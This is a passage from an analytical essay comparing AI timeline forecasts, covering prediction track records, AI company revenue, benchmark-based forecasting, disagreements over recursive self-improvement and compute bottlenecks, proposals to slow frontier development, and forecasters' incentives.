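These headlines are in the ledger's wording and leave out any "probably" or "may" in the original statements. Musk's prediction failed on any reading, because people still set the direction of research at the leading AI companies a year after its deadline. Whether Amodei's came true depends on whose code he meant. AI did not write 90% of the world's code in 2025, but by 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its own products and systems. Altman's prediction is even vaguer. Coding agents were spreading quickly by late 2025, while the general-purpose assistants that companies advertised that year struggled to find users, as "AI 2027" had predicted.

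Exact wording also matters for an older forecast in the ledger. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". The ledger marks this wrong because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth refutes his advice, but it doesn't show whether software had become better than radiologists at reading scans, which is what he forecast.

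The ledger's one correct prediction came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who bet the AI researcher Paul Christiano that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025. One correct prediction in five would be a poor record for an ordinary forecaster, but the ledger's predictions were chosen for being attention-grabbing, and five is a small sample.

Todd judges company leaders less harshly. He finds that they were largely the only group to expect too much progress, and only by a little. Events they expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. By that standard, the leaders' forecasts for the past year and a half were more accurate than those of superforecasters, even though the leaders have a commercial reason to promise fast progress.

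Kokotajlo and colleagues note that by early 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Stretching five years by the same factor of one to three would give 2030 to 2040. Todd's rule may not hold for these forecasts, though, because it comes from claims about the next few months, mostly about abilities that AI already partly had. Musk's failed prediction is the only one of the three that concerned anything like human-level AI, and the other long-range claims remain open. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives the range of industry leaders' dates as 2026 to 2029, so the earliest can soon be checked.

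### Revenue and the wider economy

AI companies' revenue has grown faster than nearly everyone expected. Superforecasters on the expert panel thought OpenAI and Anthropic together would reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that they passed $100 billion in July. "AI 2027" has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd was one of the few whose forecast may have been too high, with a median of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year.

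These comparisons need care because the revenue figures behind them have changed. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Axios, October 2026) explained that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI had counted sales through partners in full. Without counting them that way, the figure was about $50 billion. Any total that used the higher figure was too large, and the two companies may have passed $90 billion later than July. The superforecasters were still too low, since $50 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic make $115 billion. But Anthropic counts partner sales in full, so this sum mixes two methods.

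Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. In March 2025 he wrote that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". The share of work tasks done with AI's help was higher than the typical forecast of 4% at the end of 2025, but still only 5.7%.

The AI Digest respondents made the opposite mistake about public opinion. Some of those with the highest forecasts expected job losses to make technology a leading national worry during 2025, but this did not happen.

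### Why good benchmark forecasts don't settle the date

In the AI Digest survey, the people who forecast benchmarks best disagreed about when human-level AI would arrive. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. Individual scores on the benchmark questions ran from about −6 to 2, with the early group averaging −0.014 and the later group +0.059. A difference that small would often arise by chance (p = 0.39).

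Respondents who expected human-level AI sooner tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but the link was weak. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, and much of their disagreement is about how much benchmark scores reveal about how far AI still is from human level. Someone who thinks benchmarks leave out most of what makes a worker useful can forecast rapid gains on all of them and still expect human-level AI in the 2060s.

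The rule for updating on evidence makes this exact. Take two views of the future, A and B:

*odds of A over B after a result = odds before × (probability of the result under A ÷ probability under B)*

If both views gave a 30% chance to a FrontierMath score near 40%, the likelihood ratio for that score is 1 and it doesn't change the odds between them. A result helps to choose between the views only if they gave it different probabilities. Slow economic effects don't help much either, since someone who expects human-level AI in 2030 may also expect businesses to adopt it slowly.

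Results that surprise everyone in the same direction are more informative. The mathematics results should move almost any forecaster toward earlier dates, because almost all of them had thought such results unlikely. It is harder to say how far they should move. Cotra decided not to automatically raise her probability of full automation when AI reached her 2026 milestones early, because she had picked tasks that are easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI.

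The 2022 tournament tested the link between short-range and long-range judgment more directly. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had no significant correlation with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Those estimates don't predict when human-level AI will arrive, but they depend on similar guesses about AI decades from now.

One of the tournament's open questions asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts' view by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters' view by only 99 to 91, and it will be almost as hard as it is now to tell which group forecasts better.

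## Why the estimates still differ

People who agree about what AI can do today, and even about next year's benchmark scores, still give dates for human-level AI a decade or more apart. In a conversation that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on November 27, 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Patel had planned a debate but found that the two agreed on much more than he expected (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

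In 2023 Erdil's median was 36 years later than Kokotajlo's, and in 2025 he and Tamay Besiroglu told Patel that AGI would take another three decades. Erdil and Kokotajlo are now little more than a decade apart. Erdil's median of 2040 also leaves room for an early date, and he gives a 10–20% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years. If he gives full automation a 20% chance by the end of 2028, a median of 2040 implies only about a 4% chance in each year after that, assuming it hasn't already happened.

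Patel also expects AGI sooner than he did. In 2025 he gave it a 60% chance of arriving by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Company leaders predict similar or earlier dates. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, said in June 2026 that it was three to five years away. By October he had shortened that to two to three years (澎湃新闻, *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*, 2026). Elon Musk forecast AGI in 2026, which ends in less than a month.

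Some of these gaps come from different definitions, but most come from disagreements about how AI improves and what could stop it.

### Checkable and uncheckable work

AI has improved fastest at work where a computer can check the answer. Patel points out that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later they solved a Millennium Prize problem. He expects AI to improve at AI research in the same way.

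The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand something, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, and it can measure that. His example is the transformer. Many researchers had already identified its central technique before 2017, and Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years sooner. A tireless system that combined known ideas might have invented it that early.

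Cindy Wu, a critic, replied that somebody has to define a measure before a model can improve on it. In her view, most of the work of making AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers with several candidates, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. A more ambitious test is whether an AI that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. Text prediction is inexpensive to measure and companies already use it, but a good score on it doesn't show that a model can run a project.

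Patel has a better argument from history. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also worked for generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and those models became useful in many other fields. If methods discovered on checkable tasks usually help elsewhere, nobody needs a separate measure for every profession.

Some work takes very long to judge. In an interview with Patel, Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, discussed how it can take a century to tell whether a conceptual breakthrough was good. No company can reward a model for such work during training. The most direct recent test also supports the skeptics, since AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Patel concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6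 can't replace his video editor.

This disagreement alone can separate two forecasts by a decade. Imagine two forecasters, Ruth and Owen, who agree on three things:

- On checkable tasks, AI now succeeds 80% of the time at work that takes a person eight hours, and that length doubles every four months.
- On uncheckable tasks, the length is only 15 minutes.
- Human-level AI will have arrived when AI can complete uncheckable projects that take a person a work-year, or 2,000 hours.

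Going from 15 minutes to 2,000 hours takes 13 doublings. Ruth thinks skill carries over, so she expects AI to improve just as fast at uncheckable work, with a doubling every four months. Owen thinks AI can improve at such work only as fast as people can judge the results, and he expects a doubling every 13 months.

| | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable tasks at the end of 2027 | 64 hours | 64 hours |
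| Uncheckable tasks at the end of 2027 | 2 hours | about 28 minutes |
| Checkable projects of a work-year | August 2029 | August 2029 |
| Human-level AI | spring 2031 | around the start of 2041 |

Ruth and Owen predict the same score on every benchmark, because benchmarks consist of checkable tasks. Their forecasts for uncheckable work at the end of 2027 differ by a factor of four, so a careful test of such work then could show which of them is right. The evidence so far is mixed. METR's comparison of different kinds of work found similar growth rates, which supports Ruth, though it too relied on results that were fairly easy to score. Redwood Research found that AI's advantage on easily checked software tasks was much larger than the group had expected, which supports Owen.

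### Compute, experiments and automated researchers

Erdil says he disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about whether better software alone, without more compute or much more real-world data, could cause an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo thinks the feedback loop between better AI and faster research will probably run long enough to produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give that a high probability.

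The outcome depends on whether each improvement takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling in efficiency takes six months. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the last, ten doublings, or a thousandfold gain, take 27 months. If each takes 20% more time, because the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them, the same gain takes 13 years. The two cases look much alike for the first year, but the difference between them is enough to move a forecast from before 2030 to around 2040.

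METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is the best evidence that the loop has started. Cotra argues that AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than that:

1. AI speeds up the discovery of better methods, but it doesn't make training compute grow faster. If methods normally supply half the growth in effective compute, they have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
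2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labor, so the range from step 1 requires four to nine times as much labor.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which is close to her result. However, someone who believes in a compute bottleneck would also expect a tenfold gain in labor to only double progress. By the arithmetic of the first two steps, a hundredfold gain in labor would make methods improve ten times as fast and total progress about five and a half times as fast. That would still be an enormous change, unless the third step cancelled most of it.

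Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's tentative 80%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli is concerned with the compute that researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more of it. The argument uses this model:

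*software progress ∝ labor<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>*

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labor supplies 55% of the extra progress on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. The acceleration would be just as real, but continuing it would take more chips as well as better AI.

Evidence from OpenAI has a similar weakness. Patel notes that the top 10% of its researchers by AI use went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. This measures how much AI the researchers use, but it is weak evidence of how much more they discover.

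Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This supports Kokotajlo's view, but a loop would have to continue through many more doublings than anyone has observed to reach superintelligence. Erdil gave his 10–20% estimate three weeks after METR's report came out.

### Learning on the job and physical skill

Today's models learn little that lasts from the work they do, whereas a new employee gets better at a job over several months. Patel called this a huge bottleneck in June 2025. Later that year, two early OpenAI researchers made related points on his podcast. Ilya Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and Andrej Karpathy expected AGI to take another decade because the remaining problems were tractable but difficult.

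Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued for years that language models are the wrong design, and that a machine needs to learn how the physical world behaves, for example from video. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds such systems. Gary Marcus has long wanted to combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. If either of them is right, extending present trends will give too early a date, because the trends describe a kind of system that can't reach human level. Forecasters would then have to guess when someone will have a new idea, which people do badly.

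Those who expect human-level AI before 2030 mostly accept that current models lack important abilities. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once AI automates AI research. Patel still believes that models lack basic learning abilities, but he changed his forecast because he now expects AI to do the research that provides them, and to make as much progress in a single year as there was from GPT-3 to GPT-6.

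This makes the third disagreement depend heavily on the first two. An AI that can't learn on the job would have to discover how to make machines do so. That may be possible, since AI has already solved hard problems without this ability, but it requires the kind of research taste that AI lacked in METR's November test. But a single new training method produced the reasoning models in 2024, and few forecasters predicted it. The need for new ideas is therefore as much a reason to widen the range of dates as to move it later.

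Another possibility is that models need large amounts of data from each profession, which companies could collect only slowly. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, tested part of this by comparing public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in the first stage of training than better designs did, and the data improved mainly through better filtering and machine-generated text. Machine-learning researchers can filter and generate text without knowing any other profession, so automated researchers presumably could too. But the study doesn't show that filtered text can teach a model what a good manager learns in ten years.

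Physical skill matters more for Erdil's milestone than for Patel's or Kokotajlo's. Erdil expects quick progress here too. By the end of 2027, he thinks AI will control robots that fold laundry and do other simple tasks at roughly human speed, and will beat any video game sold on the large online store Steam. Even then, full automation would require robots that can do much harder work, and enough factories to build them.

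### Whether spending can keep growing

Most of the growth in training compute has come from spending, so a date before 2030 is easier to defend if the funding lasts until AI can do most research itself. In April 2026, Hassabis called compute the biggest bottleneck. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel that about a third of the compute coming online this year was for OpenAI and Anthropic.

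The optimists' best argument is that AI increasingly pays for itself. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the revenue rose.

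OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of roughly $115 billion a year in September, far below the nearly $1 trillion a year going into AI chips and data centers. If that investment grew by 70% a year, like the big cloud companies' capital spending, and the two companies' revenue grew eightfold a year, revenue would overtake investment in less than a year and a half. With threefold growth it would take nearly four years, and investment would by then have reached about $7.5 trillion a year. With twofold growth it would take more than 13 years, and investors would surely give up first. Other companies also earn money from AI, so the actual gap is somewhat smaller.

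Both sides can cite recent figures. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue at the end of November was about the same as two months earlier, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organizations, laws and habits change slowly, so AI will take decades to affect the economy even if its abilities improve quickly. The small effect on economic output so far fits their view, but revenue is growing much faster than their view implies. Their argument is also more about how quickly AI is used than how quickly its abilities improve. If AI companies are the heaviest users of their own AI, it could automate AI research before most offices have bought it.

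A fall in spending would matter less if it came after automated researchers had taken over AI research. If investors cut spending in 2028, Kokotajlo's loop of automated research might already be running on existing chips. But if the loop needs a steady supply of new chips, as Tadepalli's model suggests, progress would slow as spending fell, and a date in the 2040s would become much more plausible.

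### Deliberate slowdown

Many of the forecasts with the earliest dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Paul Christiano, for example, gives a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government will arrive within a year, but only if development continues at full speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano wants companies to pause work on better methods at the frontier until security and safety research catch up.

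The idea now has support inside the industry. In September, Amodei wrote that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, but that "progress will still seem fast" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both responded favorably, according to Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). In November, Amodei proposed legislation that included a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development (Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

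Companies have taken only modest steps so far. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In December, the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue in the meantime.

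Slowing AI development enough to delay human-level AI by years would probably require government action. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that the United States should stop antagonizing China if the world is going to need a treaty, but Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Hassabis warns that governments will almost certainly get regulation wrong if they legislate before they understand the technology, and he considers bad regulation worse than none.

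Two people can agree completely about the technology and still give different dates because they disagree about politics. Suppose both think human-level AI has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if nobody intervenes. One expects no intervention, so their median date is before 2029. The other sees a 1 in 3 chance of a treaty that delays human-level AI into the 2030s, which lowers the overall chance of arrival by the end of 2028 to 40% and moves their median past that year. Neither METR's measurements nor a better model of AI research can resolve this disagreement.

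Forecasts may also affect the outcome. If governments believed a forecast of human-level AI in 2028 and signed a treaty to slow its development, it would arrive later and the forecast would look wrong.

### Incentives and selection

AI companies gain from predicting early dates because investors pay more for a technology that will soon do most work. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and, as Karpf notes, has been promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. People who warn about AI also benefit from early dates, because a danger three years away attracts more donations and readers than one 30 years away.

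Some people also benefit from predicting later dates. A company that wants to avoid regulation can say there is plenty of time, and a researcher with a rival method has a reason to say language models will fail. LeCun now has a company that depends on that claim, although he made it long before he had the company. Critics such as Marcus have reputations to protect, as do the forecasters who have publicly committed to 2027.

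Incentives are a poor guide to who is right, because it is easy to find one for almost any statement. Even Amodei's call for a slowdown could serve his commercial interest. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race, and the leader could benefit if everyone else had to slow down too. But simple self-interest doesn't easily explain why Erdil and Besiroglu predicted that AGI was three decades away while starting Mechanize, a company dedicated to automating all work.

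Selection may matter more than dishonesty. Suppose half of all AI researchers expect human-level AI soon, and they are three times as likely as the other half to join a leading AI company. Three-quarters of the company's researchers would then expect it soon, even if none of them had learned anything there. New employees would hear the same opinion from most of their colleagues and might mistake it for independent confirmation. The selection isn't complete. Erdil works for Hassabis's company but expects full automation about a decade later than Hassabis expects AGI.

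But employees also see models that outsiders don't. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The acceleration becomes clear only when the data include unreleased models. A skeptical outsider and a worried employee might therefore both be reasoning well from the evidence they have.

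The reaction to METR's investigation helps to separate the effect of inside knowledge from the effect of who chooses to work at AI companies. METR doesn't sell AI, and according to Mowshowitz its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. When people like these shorten their timelines after seeing inside a company, or reading a report by someone who has, evidence is a more likely reason than their choice of employer. They are still not a random sample, because people who join an organization that studies dangerous AI abilities probably already took the possibility of such abilities seriously.
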